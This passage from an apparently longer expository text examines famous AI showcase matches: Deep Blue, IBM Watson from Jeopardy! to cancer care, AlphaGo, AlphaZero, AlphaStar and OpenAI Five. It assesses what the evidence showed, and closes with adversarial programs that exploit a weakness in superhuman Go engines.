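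The press also presented the match as a simple contest between humanity and a machine. *Newsweek* had advertised it as "The Brain's Last Stand", and Weber (1997) wrote in the *New York Times* article *IBM Chess Machine Beats Humanity's Champ* that Deep Blue had "unseated humanity, at least temporarily" as the best chess player on the planet. Hsu remembers that IBM and its researchers were more careful during the match and avoided calling the machine artificial intelligence, since it did one computation very well and nothing else. IBM is less careful today. Its history page calls the 3½–2½ score "a resounding victory" and links it to a future in which computers could simulate human thinking.

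### What six games could establish

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. The difference between two players' ratings predicts the share of the points each will score, with a draw counting as half a point. Equal ratings predict 50%, a 200-point rating lead predicts 76%, and a 400-point lead predicts 91%. Conversely, a player who scores a share *s* of the points has an estimated rating lead of 400 × log₁₀(*s* / (1 − *s*)).

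Deep Blue won two games, lost one and drew three against Kasparov in 1997. It scored 3.5 points out of 6, or 58%, for an estimated lead of 58 Elo points, but the uncertainty is much larger than the lead. The six results (1, 1, 0, ½, ½, ½) have a standard deviation of 0.344 and a standard error of 0.140 (0.344/√6), so a rough 95% interval for Deep Blue's true scoring rate runs from 31% to 86%. In Elo terms, it could have been between 140 points weaker than Kasparov and 310 points stronger.

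Even the experts' prediction falls inside the interval, since four points out of six for Kasparov would mean a lead of 120 Elo points for him. The interval is also too narrow, because the usual correction for such a small sample widens it to about −250 to +660. And the calculation treats the games as independent tests of two players of fixed strength, although IBM was changing the program and Kasparov admitted that game 2 had damaged his concentration for the rest of the match.

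If two equal players draw half their games, each has a 39% chance of winning a six-game match, and the match ends level only 23% of the time. At Deep Blue's scoring rate, it would have taken about 66 games for the rough interval to exclude equality. The ten games Kasparov proposed would have been far too few, though they would have tested whether surprise explained the result in May.

The order of the matches also matters, because IBM continued after losing in 1996 and stopped after winning in 1997. A player facing an equal opponent has a 39% chance of winning a single match of this kind, but a 62% chance of finishing with a win if they can play a second match after failing to win the first. This comparison overstates the role of luck in Deep Blue's case, because the 1997 machine was better than the 1996 one. Still, Kasparov led by 6½ to 5½ over the twelve games of both matches.

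Schaeffer and Plaat reached the same conclusion from the games. They thought Kasparov had played better but failed to use his chances. They also noted that IBM had paid for its match with the champion, whereas a human challenger would have had to beat other leading players first. Deep Blue might have had trouble with the style of Anatoly Karpov, the previous champion, for instance, but nobody could test this after it was retired.

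### A goal reached or a result protected

The first argument for retiring Deep Blue is that it had met its goal. Since 1980 computer scientists had been competing for a $100,000 prize for the first program to beat a reigning world champion, and Hsu describes beating the champion as a job the team wanted to finish. A second win would not have strengthened the proof that a computer could do it, and would have occupied the engineers for another year when IBM had other uses for them and the computer. IBM had no duty to maintain Deep Blue for its opponents' benefit. The company did eventually let Hsu acquire the rights to the chip, which it would have had little reason to do if it mainly wanted to prevent another match.

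On the other reading, IBM had much to lose and little to gain from a rematch. A second victory would have been smaller news, while a defeat would have let Kasparov say that IBM's first win was a fluke. Keene had placed bets, payable in champagne, that IBM would withdraw after winning. He wrote that many in the chess world would see the refusal as cynical. The cost of a rematch is not a persuasive excuse, because IBM valued the publicity from the last match at hundreds of millions of dollars.

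A company with either motive would have refused a rematch, so the refusal does not show which one IBM had. Both probably contributed. The Everest comparison is fair if IBM was claiming only that a computer could beat the world champion in a match. It does not support a claim that Deep Blue was the stronger player, because that depends on what would happen in further games. IBM could have answered most of the criticism without a third match against Kasparov by retiring Deep Blue from competition and still letting other grandmasters or programs play it under neutral supervision.

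Other developers later faced the same choice, including Google DeepMind when it retired its Go program AlphaGo. IBM later entered its Watson system in a television quiz show.

### Confirmation from other programs

Other developers answered the question Deep Blue had left open by continuing to enter their programs in matches. These programs ran mostly on ordinary computers.

| Year | Human player | Program | Program's score |
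|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Vladimir Kramnik | Deep Fritz | 4 out of 8 |
| 2003 | Garry Kasparov | Deep Junior | 3 out of 6 |
| 2003 | Garry Kasparov | X3D Fritz | 2 out of 4 |
| 2006 | Vladimir Kramnik | Deep Fritz | 4 out of 6 |

Kramnik was world champion in both of his matches. The first three results suggest that the best humans and the best PC programs were still about equal five or six years after Deep Blue's win, so the headlines of 1997 were somewhat premature. The 2006 result is stronger than Deep Blue's but comes from only six games. The 2005 match between Hydra, a special-purpose machine, and the English grandmaster Michael Adams is clearer evidence, because Hydra won by 5½ to ½, too large a margin for equal players even in a short match.

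The 2006 version of Deep Fritz examined about 8 million positions a second, a twenty-fifth of Deep Blue's speed, on a computer with one dual-core processor. Its makers had found better ways to decide which lines to search. Programs like it went on sale, so anyone could play them, set them against each other for thousands of games and measure the difference between versions. These programs soon became stronger than any human player.

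In the 2005 Computer History Museum interview, Hsu concluded that a new match would no longer interest the press because PC programs were already holding Kasparov and Kramnik to draws. He believed that a pocket-sized descendant of Deep Blue could by then have beaten Kasparov. That is plausible given how well commercial programs were playing, but nobody built one. Kasparov said in 2016 that, after reviewing the match for a book, he had more respect for Deep Blue's team and a lower opinion of the chess that he and the machine had played.

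## IBM Watson: from a quiz show to cancer care

IBM's next famous showcase after Deep Blue was Watson, a computer system that answered quiz questions. On 14 January 2011, Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the most successful contestants in the history of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, in a match that aired a month later. IBM then sold hospitals other products under the Watson name, including one that recommended cancer treatments. IBM had tested the quiz system thoroughly, but it began selling the cancer product without any trial showing that it helped patients.

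In *Jeopardy!*, the host reads a clue, and the first contestant to press a buzzer may answer. A right answer adds the clue's value to the contestant's score, and a wrong one subtracts it, so contestants need to judge how sure they are before they buzz. David Ferrucci led the IBM team, and *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, 2010) listed "The Next Deep Blue" among the project's aims, along with scientific advances and usefulness to IBM's customers.

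### How the quiz system chose an answer

IBM's team built DeepQA, which searched ordinary text for possible answers and then gathered evidence about each one. A database of answers would not have been enough because the clues were too varied. In a random sample of 20,000 clues, the team found that they asked for 2,500 types of thing, such as a fruit or a composer, and the most common type made up less than 3% of the sample.

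One clue described a liquid that cushions a cell's nucleus and splits during a stage of cell division. DeepQA first determined that the answer should be a liquid. Its many searches then produced candidates including "organelle", "plasma" and "cytoplasm". More than a hundred scoring programs compared the candidates with the clue in different ways. The program that checked whether a candidate was a liquid gave plasma 0.7 and cytoplasm, the right answer, only 0.2. But cytoplasm gained support from a passage that described it as a fluid surrounding the nucleus, because the system had learned from large amounts of text that a fluid can be a liquid.

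DeepQA then combined the scores into a single confidence value for each candidate. It had learned how much weight to give each kind of evidence from past clues with known answers. The whole process took about two hours on one processor core, so IBM spread the work over 2,880 cores to answer in two to six seconds.

A separate program decided whether to buzz. *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues, 2014) gives a simplified version of the calculation, which adds up a player's gains relative to each opponent. Suppose both opponents have answered a $1,000 clue wrongly and lost $1,000 each. A player who stays silent has gained $1,000 on each of them, or $2,000 in total. A right answer raises this to $4,000, and a wrong one reduces it to zero. If the player's confidence is *c*, buzzing is worth $4,000 × *c* on average, so the player should buzz if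 *c* is above 50%. For the first buzz on a clue, the threshold is lower, about 43% for an average human contestant, because staying silent often lets an opponent take the money. Near the end of a game, Watson simulated the remaining clues to find the threshold that gave it the best chance of winning.

### The test results behind the match

IBM's team measured progress with precision curves. They ranked each version's answers to a set of clues by confidence, then worked out what share were right if it answered only the clues it was surest of, and how that share fell as it answered more. Ferrucci's slides show curves for nine versions, from December 2006 to November 2010, two months before the match. The slides also show human performance, with one dot for each past game. The 2007 system was far below the human winners, but the last curve ran through the region where the winners' dots clustered.

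The team drew its test clues at random from past games. Ferrucci (2013) explains that this prevented the team from unconsciously choosing clues they thought Watson could answer. When one researcher sorted the clues by date, the team found that Watson did worse on those written after 2002, when the show's writers had made the clues quirkier. An average over all years would therefore have overstated Watson's ability at the current game.

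Watson also played 128 practice games against former contestants in a replica of the television studio. It won 47 of 73 games (64%) against people who had appeared on the show no more than three times. An improved version then won 39 of 55 (71%) against finalists and semi-finalists from the annual Tournament of Champions. A player evenly matched with two opponents would win about a third of the time. These results cover all the practice games, including the losses, and they support the impression the televised match gave. They also show that Watson lost about three games in ten to strong players, which viewers could not have guessed from its final score of 77,147 against 24,000 for Jennings and 21,600 for Rutter.

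### The buzzer and the choice of clues

That margin exaggerates how much better Watson was at answering clues. It received each clue as text and an electronic signal when the buzzers opened, while the human players had to react to a light or anticipate it. Tesauro and colleagues estimated that when Watson and two of the very best players all tried to buzz, Watson would buzz first about 70% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three had equal reflexes. They also estimated that such players try to answer about 86% of clues and are right on 92% of those. Jennings and Rutter probably knew many of the answers that Watson gave first.

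The objection applies to the match but not to the precision curves, which involve no buzzer. The curves show that by late 2010 Watson could answer *Jeopardy!* clues about as well as winning contestants, even if it would have won fewer games had it buzzed more slowly.

For the practice games, the show's producers supplied complete sets of clues from episodes they had taped but not yet broadcast. This limited IBM's ability to choose clues that suited Watson, and neither IBM nor the contestants could have seen the clues beforehand. IBM and the producers did agree to leave out clues that used sound or pictures. The format also helped Watson, since almost every clue had one short, factual answer that somebody had already written down.

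### From DeepQA to Watson for Oncology

IBM's first medical tests resembled the quiz show. Ferrucci's team ran the unmodified *Jeopardy!* system on 188 diagnosis questions from a quiz for doctors, such as naming the rash associated with Lyme disease. Advising on a cancer patient's treatment is a different task because it has no answer key. DeepQA had learned from thousands of past clues with known answers, but nobody can observe how a patient would have fared on a treatment they did not receive.

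In 2012 IBM made an agreement with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, whose doctors filled this gap with their own judgement, deciding what patient information Watson for Oncology needed and which treatments it should recommend. The medical news site STAT watched a training session for its 2017 investigation, republished by Scientific American as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. Three cancer specialists and five IBM engineers discussed which treatments for bladder cancer the product should show in green (recommended), orange (an alternative) or red (not recommended). The specialists had little evidence for patients whose cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy, but still had to choose.

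The parts of Watson for Oncology most like the quiz system had supporting roles. The product could extract text from patient records, though a clinician had to verify it, and it searched the medical literature for studies to show alongside its advice. The advice came from the training doctors had given the system, not from those studies, so the two could conflict. Taewoo Kang, a South Korean surgeon, said the product sometimes recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy drug, for patients whose breast cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes, and cited a study of patients whose cancer had spread there.

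IBM described the product differently. Deborah DiSanzo, who ran its Watson Health division, told STAT that the sheer amount of data removed any bias that Memorial Sloan Kettering's involvement might introduce. IBM later said she had meant Watson in general. But the hospital's Andrew Seidman called its influence "a very unapologetic bias", grounded in its doctors' long experience.

Most of Watson's training cases were invented. According to STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018), one or two doctors trained the system for each type of cancer, using hypothetical patients. By July 2017, the number of cases ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer. Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that it had used historical patients at first, but that old cases don't necessarily reflect the newest treatments and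 invented ones can cover a wider range of options. This is a reasonable argument if someone checks that the invented cases resemble real patients, but it does not justify what IBM was telling customers. In 2018 John Kelly, a senior vice president, said that Watson "has ingested all of the Memorial Sloan data, historic patients and results."

### The MD Anderson project

The University of Texas's MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston was one of IBM's first medical partners. Its Oncology Expert Advisor was a separate project from Watson for Oncology. According to ITPro's *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (2017), the Advisor was meant to apply Watson to the records of patients with lung cancer and leukaemia so that clinicians could advise on care and match patients with clinical trials. The hospital shelved the project after more than three years.

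The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin's abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn't follow standard procedures* (2017) reported that a university audit found MD Anderson had spent $62.1 million on the Watson project and sidestepped the university's procurement rules. Engadget (2017) added that the hospital kept payments just below the level that needed board approval and did not tie them to concrete results. The auditors called the system "not ready" for full use, although doctors told them they were impressed with it. The project had switched its emphasis from leukaemia to lung cancer, and the system was incompatible with the hospital's new medical-records software.

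IBM replied that the audit had assessed procurement, not the technology, and that the system had reached 90% accuracy in supporting lung cancer decisions. The first point is largely right. The audit is good evidence of poor management but weak evidence about the quality of Watson's advice. But Lynda Chin, who had led the project, told STAT about technical problems too. Her team found it much harder than expected to get Watson to read the abbreviations and errors in medical records. The team also had too few patients to learn which treatments worked for whom. Chin said that even 10,000 people with lung cancer was not a large number once doctors divided them into subgroups.

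### Agreement with doctors

Most published research on Watson for Oncology measured *concordance*, the share of patients for whom its advice agreed with that of doctors, usually a hospital's team of specialists. *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer* (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2019) describes three categories of advice: "Recommended", "For consideration" and "Not recommended". Researchers commonly counted a match if the doctors' choice fell into either of the first two. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) applied this definition to nine studies with 2,463 patients.

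The results in the table vary widely. The Shanghai figures come from *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy*, the Danish one from STAT's investigation, and the others from the review of earlier studies in *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*.

| Place | Patients' cancers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| India | breast | 93% |
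| India | colon | 81% |
| Thailand | nine types, past cases | 81% overall; 56% for cervical, 94% for rectal |
| China | lung | 96.9% |
| China | breast | 79% |
| Shanghai | colorectal, 250 patients | 91% overall; 72% for stage II rectal |
| Denmark | not specified; unpublished | about 33% |

High agreement shows that the product could reproduce specialists' usual choices, but not that patients did better. Suppose doctors choose the best treatment for 80 patients out of 100, and Watson agrees with them on 90. Watson has chosen the best treatment for 70 patients if the doctors were right in all ten disagreements, and for 90 if Watson was right in all ten. A concordance study would report 90% in both cases. Where Watson agrees with the doctors, its advice doesn't change the treatment, though it may save time.

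Counting two categories as agreement also makes a match more likely. If three treatments are plausible and the product lists two of them as acceptable, a doctor who picked one of the three at random would agree with the product two-thirds of the time.

Low agreement does not prove that Watson's advice was bad. In one Chinese comparison, the main reason for disagreement was cost. In South Korea, researchers found that national insurance did not cover the breast cancer treatment Watson recommended most often. Checking whether patients did better when their doctors had agreed with Watson cannot settle the question either. *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2020) examined how concordance related to prognosis in gastric cancer, but it used past cases, and doctors may depart from standard advice because a patient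 is frail or very ill. A better test would randomly assign some doctors or hospitals to use the product and compare survival, side effects and quality of life.

The strongest argument for Watson for Oncology was that it could help in places with few specialists. One hospital in Mongolia's capital had no cancer specialists, and its doctors followed Watson's advice almost every time. Advice that usually matched a specialist's could have helped patients a great deal if the alternative was a generalist's guess, but a generalist was also less likely than a specialist to notice a bad recommendation.

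### IBM's internal assessment

By September 2017, IBM had been selling the product for three years without running a clinical trial. STAT found that every study but one came from a paying customer or had a co-author from IBM. IBM replied that it had worked with researchers and presented data at conferences and in peer-reviewed journals. Andrew Norden, who had just left IBM as a deputy health chief, compared demands for a trial to asking for a randomised trial of parachutes. The comparison is poor because a parachute's benefit is obvious, as almost everyone dies without one, whereas most cancer patients would have received similar treatment without Watson.

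Norden, an IBM executive, had been more critical inside the company. STAT obtained parts of two presentations he gave to IBM managers in June and July 2017. In one, he wrote that the design of IBM's concordance studies made unfavourable results unlikely. He also warned that a rigorous study would be very risky while IBM was selling the product, because the results could embarrass the company and damage its business. He was describing reasons not to run a trial at all, whereas drug companies have sometimes run trials and left unfavourable results unpublished.

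The presentations also reported "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". In one, the product recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, although the drug carries a warning against its use in patients with serious bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed this was a system test and not advice for a real patient. The documents did not mention any harm to patients. They show that IBM managers knew of serious faults, but not how often the product gave dangerous advice.

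*Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* (Morris, 2018) includes IBM's fuller reply. The company called the report inaccurate and out of date. It said it had released 11 software updates in the past year, which added national treatment guidelines. It also said that 230 hospitals used its oncology and genomics products, which had supported the care of more than 84,000 patients. The updates may well have fixed some of the faults. The number of patients measures only how widely hospitals used the products.

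### What the hospitals thought they were buying

The *Jeopardy!* match was a sound showcase, and IBM had good data to support it. The match showed that a computer could find short, factual answers in text and judge how reliable they were. But hospitals that bought the cancer product under the Watson name were getting the treatment preferences of a few New York doctors. Robert Garrett, who ran a hospital group in New Jersey, believed the product drew on how doctors around the world treated colon cancer and what had worked best. It didn't, although that would have been a natural extension of what Watson did on television.

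Along with the quiz show, Memorial Sloan Kettering's reputation and years of advertising with celebrities such as Serena Williams and Bob Dylan helped sell the product. According to the internal documents, a doctor at Jupiter Medical Center in Florida told IBM that his hospital had bought it partly "for marketing" and could not use it for most cases. The Danish hospital avoided this mistake by comparing Watson's advice with its own doctors' decisions before buying, and then turned the product down.

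In 2022 IBM sold its Watson Health assets to Francisco Partners, a private equity firm, which turned them into a separate company called Merative.

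## Go, StarCraft and Dota: matches, tests and retirement, 2016–2019

The next famous showcases came from two AI laboratories, DeepMind in London, which Google bought in 2014, and OpenAI in San Francisco. DeepMind beat leading players of the board game Go in 2016 and 2017 and of the video game StarCraft II in 2018. OpenAI beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019. DeepMind retired its Go program right after its last match, but entered its StarCraft program anonymously in an online league. OpenAI let the public play its Dota program for four days after announcing the program's retirement.

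### AlphaGo's matches and retirement

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. Go has too many possible moves for a search like Deep Blue's, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that no scientist had found good rules of thumb for the game. DeepMind's program, AlphaGo, used neural networks. Training adjusts a network's millions of internal numbers, called weights, until its output fits the training examples. AlphaGo's networks suggested promising moves and estimated who was winning, and a search then explored those moves.

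AlphaGo first beat Fan Hui, a three-time European champion, 5–0. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the game's history, 4–1. According to TechSpot, many people had expected AlphaGo to lose. In May 2017 it beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0 in Wuzhen, China. Hong Kong Free Press (2017) reported the same day that AlphaGo would not compete again.

Three wins are weak evidence by themselves, since a player has a one-in-eight chance of winning three games in a row against an equal opponent. But AlphaGo had played professionals online earlier that year under the name Master, and the AI researcher Irpan (2019) gives its record in those games as 60–0. A program that won 95% of its games would have less than a 5% chance of winning 60 in a row. Unlike Deep Blue, AlphaGo retired with a record that settled whether it was stronger than the best humans in ordinary play.

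In *AlphaGo's next move*, Hassabis and Silver (2017) explained why DeepMind was retiring AlphaGo from competition. They called the Ke Jie match the "highest possible pinnacle" for AlphaGo as a competitor, and said the team would now develop general algorithms that might help scientists. They also published 50 of AlphaGo's games against itself and promised a teaching tool and a final paper. DeepMind had described the first version of AlphaGo in *Nature* in 2016, and the paper on its successor, AlphaGo Zero, appeared there in October 2017. Hassabis and Silver hoped that other developers would use the papers to build their own strong Go programs.

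DeepMind did not release AlphaGo's code or trained weights, and gave outsiders no way to play against it. The professionals who first saw the 50 games found the play beautiful. But AlphaGo's opponent in each game evaluated positions exactly as it did, so the games give little evidence of how AlphaGo would respond to someone who deliberately played strange moves.

### AlphaZero and Stockfish

In December 2017 DeepMind applied the same approach to chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, given only the rules. For each position, its network estimates the final result and assigns a probability to each possible move. The program uses these to choose which continuations to explore, and this search usually finds better moves than the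 network first suggested. Training then adjusts the network to bring its probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimate closer to the actual result of the game. The improved network guides a better search in the next games.

DeepMind trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each of chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), using the same method and almost the same settings. *Learning to Play* calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a method can be both general and strong.

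In chess, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. DeepMind released a few example games, and an online chess database's entry for the match, *AlphaZero*, lists ten, all AlphaZero wins. Anyone who studied only those games saw only wins, although almost three-quarters of the match had ended in draws. The paper gave the full score, so DeepMind chose which games to show but did not conceal the result.

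In *AlphaZero Chess*, Doggers published a complaint from Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors. Romstad objected that each program had exactly one minute per move, although Stockfish's developers had worked hard on programming it to decide when to use extra time. The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) made the same objection. Romstad added that DeepMind had used a year-old version of Stockfish, with more parallel search threads than anyone had properly tested and too little memory for storing positions it had already analysed. He expected many more draws under normal conditions.

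Romstad also thought it misleading to stress that AlphaZero had overtaken Stockfish after four hours of training. DeepMind had used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the training games, which would have taken a single chip more than two years.

DeepMind answered with a larger test, published in *Science* in December 2018. ChessBase's *Full AlphaZero paper is published* (2018) describes the new conditions.

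| | 2017 preprint | 2018 Science paper |
|---|---|---|
| Games in the main match | 100 | 1,000 |
| Thinking time | one minute per move | three hours per player, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's search threads | 64 | 44, on 44 processor cores |
| Stockfish's memory for positions | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| Games released | 10 | 210 |

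DeepMind also tested a newer version of Stockfish, gave Stockfish a book of prepared openings, used the openings from a computer-chess championship, and ran matches in which AlphaZero had only a third or a tenth of Stockfish's time. The new experiment corrected most of the specific faults critics had named.

The rerun confirmed that AlphaZero was stronger, since it won 155 of the 161 games that had a winner. But its score fell from 64% in 2017, a lead of 100 Elo points, to 57% in the longer match, a lead of 52. ChessBase called the two results roughly the same and put the later lead at 104 points, which does not fit the score. Draws rose from 72% to 84% of games, as Romstad had predicted. Some of that increase probably came from the longer thinking time, which reduces losing mistakes by strong programs, so it is hard to say how much the original conditions had handicapped Stockfish.

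Despite the better conditions, outsiders still had no access. DeepMind released an outline of the code with the Science paper, but not the program. Hikaru Nakamura, a leading grandmaster, had told Doggers in 2017 that anything the public couldn't use "just isn't legit". Volunteers pooled their computers to train an open program of the same kind, Leela Chess Zero, as Romstad had suggested.

### AlphaStar's view of the map and speed of action

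StarCraft II is a real-time war game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight. They can't see most of what their opponent is doing, and human players see detail only in the part of the map their camera shows. Professionals carry out hundreds of actions a minute, and a program that acts even faster could win despite making poor decisions.

In January 2019, DeepMind announced that its program AlphaStar had beaten two StarCraft II professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each in December 2018. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) says the matches took place "under professional match conditions" and without restrictions on the game. AlphaStar could play only one of the game's three races (factions), on one map. TLO had to use that race too, although he specialised in another.

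AlphaStar also did not use a camera. It received information about every unit visible to its side, across the whole map at once, so it never had to decide which battle to watch. DeepMind then trained a version that had to move a camera, and MaNa beat it in a live exhibition game.

The dispute over speed was harder to settle. DeepMind reported that AlphaStar averaged 277 actions a minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, which suggests that it was slower than both. Five days later, DeepMind clarified that TLO's figure was inflated by keyboard shortcuts that register many actions at once, and that AlphaStar's bursts of useful actions were sometimes faster than either player's. A whole-game average includes long quiet periods, but a few seconds of precise control in a battle can decide who wins. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* largely accepts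 that speed and accuracy explain AlphaStar's victory, but argues that any fair comparison must also account for mouse precision, camera control and the difference between combat and other actions.

DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking or its view of the map. Its main evidence was that the camera version had become almost as strong as the original on an internal leaderboard. This was reasonable evidence, but outsiders had seen the camera version play only once, when it lost to MaNa. That loss was weak evidence against DeepMind's conclusion, since it was a single game by a prototype with a week's training.

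The match format also prevented the professionals from adapting to their opponent. DeepMind had trained many versions of AlphaStar, and The Escapist points out that each played a single game. A player who noticed a weakness could not try to exploit it in the next game, as they would against a human in a best-of-five match.

DeepMind changed nearly all of this for its next test. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, Nature, October 2019) describes a version of AlphaStar that used a camera and could play all three races. It could take at most 22 separate actions in any five seconds. DeepMind entered it under anonymous accounts on Battle.net, the game's official online service, which chose its opponents and the maps. The opponents had agreed to take part in the experiment but did not know when they were facing AlphaStar.

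The final version played 30 games with each race. Its ratings were 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835, above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* described this as beating all but the very best. The result is less dramatic than 10–0 against professionals but much more informative, because it comes from games against a range of opponents that DeepMind did not choose.

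In January, DeepMind had rated the camera version above 7,000 on its internal leaderboard. Under the statistical model behind the Battle.net ratings, a player rated 7,000 would beat one rated 6,275 about nine times in ten. The gap shows why a developer's private rating can't replace results against outside players, though it doesn't prove that the internal figure was wrong, because the two versions played under different restrictions.

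The anonymous test was limited because players who don't know they are facing a program can't look for its weaknesses. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly measure how well AlphaStar would hold up against repeated attempts to exploit it. They cut short an earlier round of testing because players had identified AlphaStar after 50 games. The paper also includes TLO's statement that the new restrictions felt very fair. He was well placed to judge, but he had joined the team and was one of the paper's authors. The team released recordings of all the online games, so other players could check his opinion.

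### OpenAI Five and the public Arena

In Dota 2, two teams of five players each try to destroy a building in the other team's base. On 13 April 2019, OpenAI's program OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none. OpenAI (2019) noted that OpenAI Five and AlphaStar had both previously beaten good professionals in private but lost to them in public, so this was the first time either program had beaten professionals on a live broadcast.

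*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the match used 17 of the game's 117 heroes and left out items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written rules decided which items the program bought. Irpan found the small choice of heroes disappointing, because strategies the program learned with so few might not carry over to the full game, which limited what human players could learn from it. The limit also made it easier to choose heroes, because there are about 9.8 million ways to fill the two teams from 17, few enough for a computer to evaluate every one before the match. With all 117, there are about 45 quadrillion. OpenAI had tried training with 25 heroes but reported that the program wasn't learning the new ones fast enough to reach professional level in time.

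Irpan also pointed out that OG, despite its title, ranked only 11th on one list of teams that week, but he thought this mattered little because OpenAI Five had also won private matches against three other professional teams. He was more interested in an interview with OG's captain, Johan "N0tail" Sundstein, who said that his team would win at least one game out of five and, given 50 games, would start winning "very very reliably". Sundstein had just lost and his claim was untested, but OpenAI was about to let thousands of other people play against OpenAI Five.

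OpenAI announced on 15 April that it was retiring OpenAI Five as a competitor. From 18 to 21 April it let anyone who registered play against the program, in an event called the OpenAI Five Arena. Few developers have publicly tested a program's limits in this way after a famous victory. Berner and colleagues explain that one win over the champions did not show how the program would handle unusual play, and that they wanted to find out whether creative opponents could beat it consistently.

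OpenAI Five played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams and lost 42, a win rate of 99.4%. Human teams abandoned 3,140 of the games, which OpenAI counted as wins because players often leave when they are losing. Without those games, the program won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%. Including them therefore made little difference, and OpenAI explained its counting method in the paper.

Twenty-nine teams beat the program at least once, and one of them won ten games in a row. That streak would have been practically impossible if every game had carried the same 1% chance of a human win. The team was presumably very good, but it had also found a method. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* explains that the method kept working because OpenAI had switched off the program's learning.

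According to ONE Esports, the team did this by avoiding large group fights, where OpenAI Five was strongest, and attacking buildings in parts of the map where the program's heroes were absent. The players also killed the computer-controlled soldiers marching toward their base. Buildings are much harder to damage when no enemy soldiers are nearby, so this kept their base safe while they attacked. When the program's heroes came after them, the players escaped using invisibility, which the program had not learned to handle well.

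Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, read the results more favourably. In GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, he said nobody had found the "easy-to-execute exploits" that work against conventional game programs, and that this gave him more confidence that future AI systems could be robust. His claim about exploits is fair, since almost everyone lost and the winning method took skill. But the Arena lasted only four days, and one team had already learned to win repeatedly, much as N0tail had predicted. The 99% success rate is good evidence of how the program did against the average team that tried, but not of how it would do against a team that had studied it.

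After the Arena, OpenAI trained a second version, called Rerun, which won more than 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. The public never played Rerun, so nobody outside OpenAI could check whether players could still have beaten it by avoiding group fights.

### How amateurs' opponents beat superhuman Go programs

AlphaGo never had a public trial like the Arena, but DeepMind's papers were detailed enough for other developers to build and release similar programs. One, ELF OpenGo, won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. KataGo, which the programmer David Wu published in 2019, beat ELF OpenGo and became the strongest Go program available to the public. These programs confirmed that DeepMind's method produced superhuman play, and anyone could experiment on them.

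In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested whether a program as strong as KataGo could still have a weakness that an opponent could reliably exploit. They trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only how to beat KataGo, not how to play well in general. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

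The first adversary tricked KataGo into ending the game too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed in positions where it had more territory by human standards but was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. The trick worked only when KataGo did little or no searching. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

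The researchers repeated the training against the corrected KataGo and got a much more serious attack. The new adversary encourages KataGo to surround a group of the adversary's stones with a connected ring, then surrounds and captures that ring. A human player would see the danger and could easily avoid it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture, too late to prevent it.

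The adversary won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without searching. It won 97% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. Even when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, it lost 72% of 50 games.

The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but the adversary loses to amateurs. Wang and colleagues describe this result as *non-transitive*, like rock, paper, scissors. Elo ratings can't represent it because they put every player on a single scale, where a much higher-rated player is expected to beat a much lower-rated one nearly every time.

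People could use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned it from the adversary's games and, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players used the trick against ELF OpenGo and several other strong programs, including FineArt, whose code is private.

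### Attempts to repair the weakness

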